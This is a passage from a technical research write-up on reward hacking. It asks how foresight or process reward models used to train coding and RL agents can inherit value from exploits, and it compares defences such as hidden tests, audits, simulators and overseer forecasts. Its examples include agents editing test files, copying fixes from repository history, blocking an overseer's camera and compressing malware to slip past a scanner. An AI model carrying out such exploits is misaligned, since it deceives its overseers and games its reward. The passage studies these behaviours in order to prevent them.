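Freezing helps more against exploits that take skill. Suppose the early policy's edits usually break the test file, so that only 10% lead to reward, while the trained agent's edits work 95% of the time. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of a step-scoring model into two parts:

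$$f - q_{\text{new}} = (f - q_{\text{old}}) + (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}})$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $q_{\text{old}}$ is the success rate of the policy that produced the labels, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the current policy's success rate. For the test edit, an accurate frozen model has an error of 0 in the first part and −0.85 in the second. In mathematics this mismatch is a defect, but in the coding example it stops the agent from learning the hack. The mismatch also affects honest steps. If the agent becomes good with a debugger, the frozen model still scores opening one by the early policy's poor results.

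Updating also carries risks. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compared frozen and continually updated step-scoring models for training a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. With simple updating, the scoring model's accuracy fell toward chance, and the language model did worse than with the frozen version. Updating helped only with a scheme for balancing the updates.

### Screening each update

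Developers who want to keep updating can screen new data first. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this for agents in small simulated worlds. They start with a seed dataset that contains no hacks. On it they fit a reward model, which predicts the observed reward for a single action, and a value function, which predicts the return from an action onward. Together, these estimate the return of a run:

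$$\hat G = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat q_n$$

The reward model predicts the reward $\hat r_t$ for each of the first $n$ steps, and the value function predicts the return $\hat q_n$ from there on. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight.

The agent then enters the full environment, where hacks are possible. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one on past experience plus the surprising step and the other on past experience alone. Both copies run from the same starting states, and the return estimator, frozen during the comparison, scores the runs. If the copy trained on the new step scores lower, the method discards the step and restarts the episode. Otherwise, it adds the step to the agent's experience and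 can later use it to update the estimator too.

Four of the seven tasks are grid worlds. In Box Moving, the agent should move a box up, but the full version has a faulty cell that gives 5 points, and collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The seed data for these tasks came from safe versions without the hack. The other three tasks are robot simulations. In one, an arm gets 50 extra points for holding its tip in a hidden spot for 15 steps. Their seed data came from random movements, because these rarely trigger the hack.

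Over ten random seeds per task, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, while ordinary agents hacked. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every seed, although most agents hadn't yet learned the best policy there. Without this training, the method did no better than ordinary learning.

Much of the method's success comes from the seed data. Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the seed phase and let the agent learn from its predictions without screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, a grid world where a shortcut is penalized only if a supervisor is present, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In the remaining task, Tomato Watering, the comparison wasn't fair because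 the screening method had a world model whose predictions the hack couldn't distort. The clearest evidence for screening therefore comes from one grid world.

Another variant compared the agent before and after a single update, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, the estimator had already learned to assign the hack a high value. Refitting a foresight model causes the same problem.

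Screening works only while the estimator ranks runs that hack below honest ones. If its estimates are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the method rejects every step that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee applies to each comparison separately, so it doesn't limit the total loss over many accepted steps. The seed data can also contain the flaw. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent kept collecting boosts instead of following the course, and an estimator that had learned the reward for boosts would let this behaviour through. When the number of steps $n$ was too small, a hacking agent that stayed in place could also outscore an honest one that first had to cross a stretch of low reward.

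The experiments included no language models. Each check in the grid worlds typically took 10,000 extra updates, which would require far too much compute for a large model at every surprising step. Developers of a coding agent could screen whole batches of episodes instead. They would fit one foresight model with the new batch and one without, briefly train an agent on each, and score both agents with the current foresight model. If the current model had learned from outcomes measured with restored test files, it would give the test-editing agent a low score, and the developers would reject the batch. But they would accept the batch if the current model had learned from read-only files and relied on the number of failing tests, and the next foresight model would then learn to score the exploit highly.

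### Hidden tests as labels

The agent can train on one set of tests while the foresight model learns from another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) already has most of this design. It trained coding agents on the verdicts of a leaky evaluator and used a strict one only to check for hacks. A foresight model could learn from the strict verdicts on the same episodes. If an agent edited a visible test and submitted without fixing the bug, the episode's label would then be 0.

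Hidden tests can also be more informative than visible ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated good programs from bad ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had one. A foresight model trained on the visible test results would have learned little about which early steps lead to a sound program.

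Some hacks pass both sets of tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, reports three cases in which Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every test because the tests were badly chosen, and one in which Gemini edited the test file. It reports no other such hacks on problems with clear instructions, which is encouraging. But an agent that looked up the real fix in the repository's history would pass any hidden test, since the code is correct, and the foresight model would learn to approve the search.

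As with audits, refitting the foresight model can teach the agent the hidden tests' weaknesses. Hidden tests take less work than audits and can grade every episode, but unlike a careful auditor, they can't detect how a program managed to pass.

### Removing detected exploits

Filters miss more hacks in multi-turn episodes, which matter most here. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested language models as detectors on 5,021 examples of hacking and honest behaviour. The two best were more than 93% accurate. But the four strongest models with complete results caught a smaller share of the hacks in two collections of multi-turn tool-use episodes than in the rest of the data, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Those two collections also differ from the rest in other ways, such as length and type of task, so the number of turns may not be the cause.

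*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 45% when it judged coding episodes one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. To see how such rates affect the labels, suppose 100 episodes include a test edit, and 95 of them earned a reward by exploit while 5 failed. Developers could delete the exploits they catch or keep them with a label of 0.

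| Share of exploits caught | Score for the edit after deleting them | Score after relabelling them as 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 63% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The honest patch scores 0.7. Deleting the detected exploit episodes lowers the edit's score below 0.7 only if the detector catches about 88% of exploits, while relabelling them requires it to catch just over 26%. Developers with an imperfect detector should therefore keep the episodes and change their labels.

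### Simulated outcomes

Developers can also finish the episodes in a simulator where editing a test has no effect. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) built a partial simulator for coding agents. Real software handles file edits, one language model predicts what programs would print, and another acts as the test runner. The simulated runner receives the official tests along with the agent's changes, so the agent presumably couldn't pass by editing its own copy of the tests.

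The runner makes other mistakes too. About 22% of the changes that its best version accepted failed the real tests. When the researchers trained an agent against a less accurate version that gave verdicts without reasoning first, episodes became much shorter after step 20. The agent had learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the runner accepted. Training was stable with a version that reasoned first. A foresight model that learned from the weaker runner would approve steps toward these invalid fixes, but the agent's real test results would then get worse, which would alert the developers.

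*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_2(\pi)$ its return in the simulator, with the same reward function in both. A value inversion is a pair of policies for which

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

An inversion is a pair of policies where one has the higher return in the real environment and the other has the higher return in the simulator. The paper calls the two environments exploitable if an inversion exists. Its main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy. Such a set contains an inversion unless the two environments rank all its policies identically or one environment gives them all the same return. If a small change to a policy raises the return in one environment and lowers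 it in the other, the policies before and after the change form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, one of the two exceptions must hold.

In the coding example, the flawed reward ranks editing tests above honest repair in the real environment, and the simulator is useful because it reverses that ranking. The theorem implies that any simulator that differs from reality must reverse some comparisons, but it doesn't determine which ones. Developers need a simulator that reverses the comparisons involving exploits and leaves the ranking of honest strategies nearly unchanged.

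The theorem also doesn't say that an inversion is large or that training will find it. For large inversions, the paper derives a safe horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $\delta$, no two policies can be ranked in opposite ways by more than $\varepsilon$ in both environments as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

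$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. MONA's one-step training doesn't help, because the foresight model's labels still depend on the whole simulated episode. If a test edit always works in reality and never in the simulator, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$. It is more useful to compare the simulator with an imaginary copy of the real environment in which only the exploit fails.

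Mixing in real outcomes can correct a simulator. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents on machine-learning competitions and had a language model predict each solution's score. Their larger agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 16.1 when trained on predicted scores alone and 18.8 when trained on real ones. When they actually ran about 10% of the solution groups and used the results to correct the predictions, it reached 21.6, using less than a third of the compute needed to train on real scores alone. But if editing the tests raises the real reward, those real runs bring the exploit back, so they would need to be scored with hidden tests or audits.

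### States that separated data miss

A separate environment, policy or simulator also gives the foresight model fewer examples of the states that the agent will reach, and even small differences can matter. When Opryshko and colleagues raised the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from 1 to 10, which changed only how the grid looked, their method detected hacks less consistently. Sun and colleagues found that a coding agent solved 68.4% of tasks with real program output and 60.2% with their best simulated output.

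The problem grows as the agent learns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states that the simulator never trained on and the simulator's responses become unrealistic. In robotics, *WoVR+* (2026) warns of actions that succeed in the simulator but fail on the real robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports one remedy, used in a system called World-VLA-Loop, which trains the simulator further on the newest policy's episodes. Applied to the coding agent, this remedy would teach the simulator that edited tests pass.

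Hidden tests and relabelling avoid most of this drawback because developers can apply them to the agent's own episodes. They are the better starting point where a sound label reward exists, and restoring the test files before grading adds useful examples of edits that fail. The combination would still miss an agent that looks up the fix in the repository's history. This search is possible in the protected environment, human programmers do it for good reasons, an early model can do it, and the copied code passes every test.

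## Models that imitate an overseer's predictions

Hidden tests, audits and simulators all label a step by what happened after it, so an exploit that earns a high label reward still raises the scores of the steps before it. Developers could instead ask overseers to rate each step before anyone knows how the episode ends, and train the foresight model to predict those ratings. An overseer who reads that a coding agent plans to copy the real fix from the repository's history can rate that step low, even though the code would pass every test.

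### Forecasts as labels

Each training example would contain the task, the steps so far, the proposed step and an overseer's forecast, such as a number from 0 to 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the standard format for mathematics, which labels each solution only with the position of its first wrong step. Training then maximizes the probability the model assigns to that position. A forecast of usefulness needs a number for every step, because a step can be correct without helping to complete the task.

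If $F$ is an overseer's forecast and the model $f$ is trained to minimize the squared error $E[(F - f(s,a))^2]$, the model at best learns $E[F \mid s,a]$, the average forecast of the overseers who supplied the labels. This average can be more reliable than any one overseer's forecast because individual errors cancel out, but it keeps the errors they share. It also hides disagreement, since a step that half of them rate 0.1 and half rate 0.7 gets the same score as one they all rate 0.4.

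Suppose overseers forecast a return of 0.4 for a setup step, but its return averages 0.9 because the agent usually goes on to complete an exploit. An honest alternative has a forecast and an average return of 0.7. A model trained on returns scores the setup step higher, so a MONA agent learns to take it. If the model is trained on the overseers' forecasts instead, the honest step scores higher and the agent learns that one. Refitting the first model on a more skilled agent's episodes could raise the 0.9, but the second model's 0.4 changes only if the overseers revise their forecasts.

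Developers need to ask the overseer how much the step helps with the task as intended. If they instead ask how likely the episode is to get full marks, an overseer who spots the exploit should answer 0.9, just as a trader in a prediction market would.

The step would also get 0.4 if its 0.9 came from a legitimate method that the overseers didn't understand, so the low score isn't evidence that the model has detected an exploit. A step that merely looks good to overseers would get a high score.

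### Grading actions that never happen

No published experiment appears to have trained a foresight model on forecasts recorded in advance, but some agents already learn from judgements made without seeing results. In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a web browser. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 256 tasks on live websites, and the researchers saved the situations it reached. The agent then proposed several new actions for each situation without carrying them out. A vision-language model received the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot marking the proposed action's target. It reasoned about whether the action would help, then graded it 0 or 1. Training used only that grade, so this is myopic optimization with approval that can't depend on what the action did.

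The two baselines did use outcomes. One imitated the agent's successful episodes, and the other rewarded actions that matched those in successful episodes. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent on three sets of web tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating successful episodes | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
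| Rewarding matches with successful episodes | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Grading proposed actions | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

Much of grading's advantage over matching probably comes from extra data, because a judge can also grade actions in failed episodes. When He and colleagues restricted every method to situations from successful episodes, matching scored 34.7% on WebVoyager and grading scored 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge. The stricter judge approved about half of the actions and the more lenient one over 70%, yet the agents did about equally well. Each action is compared only with others proposed for the same situation, so a judge's general severity mostly cancels out. The same should hold for overseers who are all slightly too pessimistic.

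The judges were general-purpose models following a prompt, and the researchers didn't look for exploits. They also didn't compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning over whole episodes. That comparison would have shown more directly what an agent loses by ignoring outcomes.

### How outcomes get back in

Returns can influence a forecast-trained model even if no label contains one.

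Overseers may learn the results of earlier episodes. Suppose they see only average scores after each round and move their forecasts a fifth of the way toward them. The setup action's rating then rises from 0.4 toward its average score of 0.9, reaching 0.5 after one round and passing the honest step's 0.7 in the fifth. If the overseers can also see how the agent earned each score, they may recognise the exploit and rate the setup action lower than before.

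Developers might also favour the overseers whose forecasts prove most accurate. Suppose 80% of overseers rate the setup action 0.4 and the other 20% rate it 0.9, for an average of 0.5. The first group has an average squared error of 0.34 when its ratings are compared with whether each episode succeeded, and the second group has 0.09. Weighting each overseer by the inverse of this error raises the model's target to 0.64, and keeping only the most accurate fifth raises it to 0.9. This can happen even if every overseer makes every forecast blind. Measuring accuracy over many kinds of steps would weaken the effect, and measuring it against audited outcomes would largely remove it, provided the audits catch the exploit.

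Calibration, which adjusts a model's scores so that, for example, steps scored 0.6 succeed about 60% of the time, is less harmful than it sounds. Heath tried two standard methods, sigmoid and isotonic calibration, on approval models that predicted recorded outcomes rather than forecasts. Both methods normally apply the same rising curve to every score, which can't lift the setup action above the honest step and at worst makes them equal. But if the curve shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, an extra 0.15 of immediate reward is enough to give the setup action the higher total. Calibrating each type of step separately is much worse, because a curve fitted only to edits of test files would move their score to 0.9, and the model would no longer imitate the overseer's predictions.

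The hardest influence to remove may be one already in the model before it is trained on any forecasts. Beigi and colleagues found that a coding model could still describe its evaluator's weaknesses after training under a correct reward, and developers might build a foresight model from such a model. Forecasts and returns roughly agree on most steps, so a model that predicts returns fits the forecasts well. If the two match on 990 of 1,000 examples and differ by 0.5 on the other ten, its average squared error is only 0.0025. Training may leave that error in place, and the model could then score a new exploit at 0.9. To counter this, developers could collect extra forecasts for steps with surprisingly high returns. The returns would then affect which steps get labels, but not the labels themselves.

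Outcomes can also affect credit directly, without going through the foresight model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes step scores from a general-purpose model with no extra training, but adds them to credit based on how the episode ended. If the step score has weight $w$, the setup action gets $0.9 + 0.4w$ and the honest step gets $0.7 + 0.7w$. The setup action therefore gets more credit whenever $w$ is below two-thirds.

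### StepWiser

A judge model that explains its verdicts can resemble a human overseer even when its training depends on outcomes. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge the next passage of reasoning in a mathematics solution, given the problem and the solution so far. The judge's instructions are to analyse the passage and decide whether it contains "any explicit errors", not whether the solution will reach the right answer.

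The training reward, however, comes from final answers. The researchers used Monte Carlo labels, with 16 continuations per passage, and gave the judge 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise. Under one of their three labelling rules, a passage is good if

$$\frac{\text{success rate after the passage}}{\text{success rate before it}} > \gamma$$

Xiong and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ for their larger judge. Under this rule, a setup action that raises the success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 and an honest step that leaves it at 0.7 both count as good, so the judge learns to approve both, although overseers would have preferred the honest step. At $\gamma = 1.2$, another value they tried, only the setup action counts as good. At either value, the judge gets a reward of 1 if it finds a reason to accept the setup action and no reward if it points out the exploit and rejects the action.

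StepWiser therefore belongs with the models trained on outcomes, but its results suggest that written reasoning changes what such a model learns. With the labelling rule above, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 against the human labels in ProcessBench. A judge trained with the same reinforcement learning but without written reasoning scored 47.9, and an ordinary classifier trained on labels from the same rule scored 35.7. The language model presumably already had some standard for mathematical errors, and reasoning let it apply that standard.

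Such a judge might reject a rare exploit that a classifier would approve. But if exploits were common in the labels, the reward would keep pushing the judge to excuse them. Problems with exactly checked answers leave little to exploit, so they can't show which influence is stronger.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outcomes less directly. The judge labels each step and then the whole solution, but it is rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution. The paper argues that this selects for careful checking when a correct verdict depends on whether the steps are valid. An exploit breaks that condition, because the judge can predict that a trick will fool the answer check whether or not it labels the trick an error. The judge might still label steps honestly, but the reward gives it no incentive to do so.

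### Noisy approval and no approval

Overseers will make mistakes even if no outcome influences them. In one set of Camera Dropbox runs, Farquhar and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to the approval. Finishing the task is worth about 1, but getting one step closer to finishing changes the value by only 0.01. With that much noise, the better of two moves gets the higher approval barely more than half the time.

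A longer optimization horizon makes up for bad approval, because the agent can count real rewards several steps ahead, but it also lets the agent learn the hack. Only a range of horizons is therefore usable. Below it the agent fails at the task, and above it the agent blocks the camera. With perfect approval, the shortest usable horizon is a single step, and noise in the approval raises this minimum. The longest usable horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the hack needed longer horizons, so the pattern stayed much the same.

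The experimenters tried every horizon in a world where they could recognise the hack, so they could find one that worked despite heavy noise. Developers with poor forecasts and an unknown exploit would have to guess which horizon to use.

MONA hacked less with no approval than with noise of 0.9, probably because the noise was part of the approval function. The noise permanently inflated the approval of some states, including some with a blocked camera, which drew the agent toward them.

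A model that imitates many overseers would reduce this kind of noise. Averaging 81 independent forecasts cuts a standard deviation of 0.9 to 0.1, which is still ten times the value of a single step in this small world. Averaging can't remove errors that all the overseers share, such as overrating a confident explanation. The experiment's random noise doesn't represent shared errors, and Heath lists correlated and adversarial errors among the conditions still to test.

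### The price of staying predictable

The main objection to imitating forecasts is that it rules out good strategies the overseers can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition".

They give an example of how accepting less reward might make an agent safer. An agent that earns money by using a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches it. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra approval, because the overseer doesn't see how it would help with the task. This works even if the overseer has never thought about compressed malware.

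The model copies the overseers' forecasts, not their actions, so the agent can still learn a step that none of them would have thought of, as long as they recognise it as useful. The agent could explain its step before they rate it, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade them of something false. Overseers can also spend a long time on each forecast. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a forecast used in training could involve a whole research project, and a foresight model could apply what it learned from a few hundred such forecasts to millions of steps.

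Some steps score 0.9 although overseers rate them 0.4. How much the two sides disagree depends partly on the share $g$ of these steps that are truly worth 0.9, which neither side has measured. Suppose the rest prepare exploits that are worth nothing. An agent trained on returns takes these steps and gets an average true value of $0.9g$, while an agent trained on forecasts takes the honest alternative and gets 0.7. Returns are the better target only if $g$ is above 0.78, or above 0.89 if each exploit is worth −1 rather than nothing.

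With an exact reward, as in Go, $g$ is 1. For a coding agent, careful audits of surprising successes could give a rough estimate of $g$. If nobody could follow an agent's plans, auditors couldn't tell brilliant steps from exploits, so developers would have to choose between the two targets without knowing $g$.

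## Testing a foresight model for inherited exploit value

Developers who train a foresight model on returns can check how much of its scores comes from exploits before they use it to train an agent. A high score for one step isn't enough to show this, because a step that prepares an exploit may also be good, legitimate work. Developers also need a second step for comparison and a second model.

### Two differences

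Let $u$ be a step that prepares an exploit and $c$ a matched step that doesn't, taken at the same point in the same task. Let $f_R$ be the foresight model trained on the label reward, and $f_A$ a model trained on the same episodes with audited labels. The inherited exploit value is then roughly

$$I = [f_R(u)-f_R(c)] - [f_A(u)-f_A(c)]$$

In this example, a coding agent's label reward is 1 if the repository's tests pass, and the audited label is 1 if an expert accepts the fix. The scores below are invented.

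| Step | Model trained on test results | Model trained on audits | $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the failing test | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Write a script that reproduces the bug | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Edit the faulty function (the matched step) | 0.70 | 0.62 | |

In the first model, the test edit scores 0.18 higher than the matched step and the script scores 0.15 higher, so we can't use this comparison to distinguish an exploit from a good habit. Comparing the two models on a single step isn't enough either. The script scores 0.08 lower in the audited model, but so does the matched step, because the experts are slightly stricter than the tests about everything. Subtracting the matched step's drop between models from the other two steps' drops leaves 0.45 for the test edit and zero for the script.

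Research on biased reward models uses similar double comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrites a response to exaggerate one suspect feature, a preference model scores both versions, and people judge 100 such pairs per feature. The method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with people and edits in both directions confirm that the feature changes the score.

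If the continuation policy completes the exploit with probability $p$, and the exploit earns $H$ in label reward but $T$ in audits, $I$ approaches $p(H-T)$. The earlier formula, $p(H-B)$, compared the exploit's label reward with $B$, what the same policy earns when it doesn't exploit. Relabelling compares it with the exploit's audited value, $T$, which is usually lower than $B$, so $I$ will often be larger than $p(H-B)$.

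The estimate is too low when auditors miss exploits. If they miss a share $m$ of them, developers measure only $(1-m)$ times the true value. For example, if auditors miss one exploit in five and developers measure 0.45, the true value is about 0.56. If auditors always miss an exploit, developers measure zero for it.

### Matched pairs of steps

The easiest test to run needs only a trained model and pairs of steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test five process reward models for mathematics. They edited 4,687 solutions in ways that should not affect correctness, by adding redundant steps, reordering independent ones, or inserting phrases such as "clearly". Adding redundant steps raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than a tenth on 47.6% of solutions.

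The same edit only slightly lowered the average score from Math-Shepherd's model, but it reduced the correlation between the model's scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.25. Random filler reduced that correlation by only about 0.01. The average difference can therefore be near zero even when individual scores have moved a lot in both directions.

Matched steps also need to be checked, because an edit can break the match. Three annotators who reviewed 500 edited solutions without seeing the scores found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Matching is harder with a foresight model, because an edit to a plan can change its chance of succeeding honestly as well as its usefulness for an exploit.

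Even perfect pairs show only that a feature changes the score, not whether the model learned this from rewarded exploits, generalized it from honest successes, or made a mistake.

### Altered states in a game

Changing two features of a state at once can reveal more than changing one. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied the critic of an agent trained with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The researchers took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond of an episode and made four versions of each: with diamonds only, the pickaxe only, both, or neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected from a random ordering.

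Comparing a single pair of states could have been misleading. Each achievement in Crafter gives reward only once, and the critic seems to use the agent's inventory to judge how much reward is left. Swapping in an inventory from late in the episode lowered the predicted value of both early and late states in 89.1% of episodes. A state with stone and the pickaxe needed to mine it therefore tends to score lower than the same state without the pickaxe, which could suggest that the critic has learned nothing about pickaxes.

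For the coding agent, the four versions would combine the test edit or the matched step with a grader that uses the agent's test files or restores the originals. If the test edit scores 0.88 with the weak grader and 0.40 with the protected one, while the matched step scores 0.70 and 0.68, the interaction is

$$(0.88-0.40)-(0.70-0.68)=0.46$$

In that case, the value the foresight model assigns to the edit depends on whether the exploit can work. The test needs no audited model, but the foresight model's input must show which grader is in use. An interaction of zero means little if the training data never included a protected grader.

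The Crafter edits were imperfect too. The researchers replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine, and they tested only diamonds within immediate reach in successful runs.

The study also found a flawed reward by accident. In 69% of evaluation episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Dying this way carries no penalty, while each lost point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, and the critic predicted a negative return in 72% of the states just before the agent died in lava. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest tasks. Scoring the same states with both agents' critics would have come close to measuring inherited value, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

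### Searching for more failures

Hand-made pairs cover only the tricks someone thought of. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, automated part of the search. Their program edits correct solutions to make the final answer wrong, and counts an exploit whenever the score goes up anyway. It sorts the edits into a grid of five types by five sizes and keeps the most damaging one in each cell, so that one successful trick doesn't crowd out the others.

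On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 exploits when the average step score counted as the score of the solution, and one when the lowest step score did. The largest gain was 0.294. Most exploits padded the wrong answer with fluent checking steps. If a solution has $k$ steps averaging $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps averaging $\bar u$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Adding four padding steps scored 0.95 to four steps scored 0.7 raises the average to 0.825. Padding can't raise the minimum, but on harder problems, scoring by the minimum still allowed 19 exploits, with gains of at most 0.020. Padding wouldn't help a MONA agent the way it helps an agent scored on the average.

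Shihab and Afrin prove that a well-filled grid can certify a low average severity. If repairs bring 96% of the cells down to a severity of 0.02, no other cell exceeds 1, and the repairs make nothing else worse, the average is at most 0.059. But no fraction below 100% limits the severity of the worst cell. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% of the original maximum after repairs to 96% of the cells, and the worst weakness didn't change between 55% and 82% coverage.

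An agent trained on the scores moves toward whatever scores highest, so the worst cell matters more than the average. A guarantee about it requires a different kind of coverage:

$$\text{worst gain} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain among the tested attacks, $L$ is how quickly the gain can change from one attack to a similar one, and $r$ is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. For attacks written in ordinary language, nobody knows $L$ or $r$. Using rough estimates from their grid, the researchers calculated a limit of 0.48 with 20 of the 25 cells tested, well above the largest gain they had found.

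In a comparison on 54 fresh problems, fine-tuning on the discovered exploits reduced the share with an exploit from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, but the largest gain fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2. Fine-tuning on random attacks worked just as well, so the grid is useful for showing what the developers have tested.

All these exploits turned a right answer into a wrong one. A label reward that checks answers would expose them, so they are the foresight model's errors. To look for inherited exploit value, the same search would have to keep edits that raise the score and still earn the label reward, but do worse in an audit.

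### Planting an exploit at a known rate

Developers can also build training data for which they know the right result beforehand. They start with exploit-free episodes, plant an exploit of their own design in varying shares of them, and fit a separate foresight model to each version. The total number of episodes should stay the same, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks among the examples that language models imitated.

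The most useful quantity to vary when testing a foresight model is how often the exploit follows the setup action, rather than the share of hacked episodes. If the exploit earns 1 and the setup action is otherwise worth 0.5, the model should score the setup action at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 when the exploit follows it 0%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. Developers can separately vary the number of episodes that contain the setup action, say from 20 to 2,000, to find out how many the model needs before its scores come close to these values.

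Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the reward instead of the data. One language model graded answers, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers also recorded the grade without the bonus, so they could see exactly when the two scores diverged. Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers.

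That association would confound a test of a foresight model, because legitimate quality would also raise the setup's score. Developers should therefore plant the exploit in both strong and weak episodes.

A planted exploit also shows whether the test itself works. When Shihab and Afrin tried their search on a Skywork model, they measured a change of exactly zero for every edit because their code had failed to read the model's scores. They discarded the run, but its results looked like perfect robustness. If a planted setup that leads to reward 80% of the time scores no higher than one that never does, developers should check for a measurement error before they trust the model.

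A successful test with a planted exploit shows that training can carry value from an exploit back to its setup, but not which natural exploits are in the real data. Those may be rarer or harder to recognise than anything a developer would plant.

### Changing only the labels

Developers can find inherited value from natural exploits by fitting two models that differ only in their labels. Both start from the same weights and train on the same episodes in the same order. Repeating each fit with several random seeds shows how much two models differ by chance.

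Experts will rarely audit every episode. If they audit 2,000 out of 50,000, the comparison model should train on the same 2,000 with their original labels, because a model trained on all 50,000 would also differ in the amount of training data. The Qwen team's comparison of label sources had this weakness because it used more than three times as many Monte Carlo examples as human-labeled ones.

Audits can also change labels for reasons unrelated to exploits. For example, experts might reject untidy code, and agents that edit tests might write untidier code. One control is to fit both models only to episodes that auditors found free of exploits, then compare them. If $I$ stays well above zero in this comparison, something other than rewarded exploits is responsible. Another control is to train a third model after relabeling a random set of successes as failures, equal in number to those the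 auditors overturned. The test edit's lead over the matched step should shrink much less in this model than in the one trained on the real audit labels.

This is the best evidence about where a score comes from, but it doesn't establish that an agent will learn the hack. In the example, $I$ is 0.45, but the model that would train the agent scores the test edit only 0.18 higher than the matched honest step. An immediate penalty of 0.2 on the test edit would make the honest step better.

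### Training an agent against the model

The most demanding test is to train agents on the scores and observe their behaviour. Developers would give two sets of MONA agents the same tasks and immediate rewards, but use $f_R$ for approval in one set and $f_A$ in the other. Auditors would then check both sets for hacking. More hacking under $f_R$ would show that the inherited value changes behaviour. The learned decision advantage, which compares an agent's decisions with a frozen model's, could also measure how much of the hack depends on skill at the payoff step.

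Developers need to record three quantities in these runs, because a high score can mean different things:

| Foresight score | Label reward | Audited outcome | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Low | The model is wrong about the label reward |
| High | High | Low | The model is right about a reward that pays for an exploit |
| High | High | High | Honest success, or an exploit that auditors miss |

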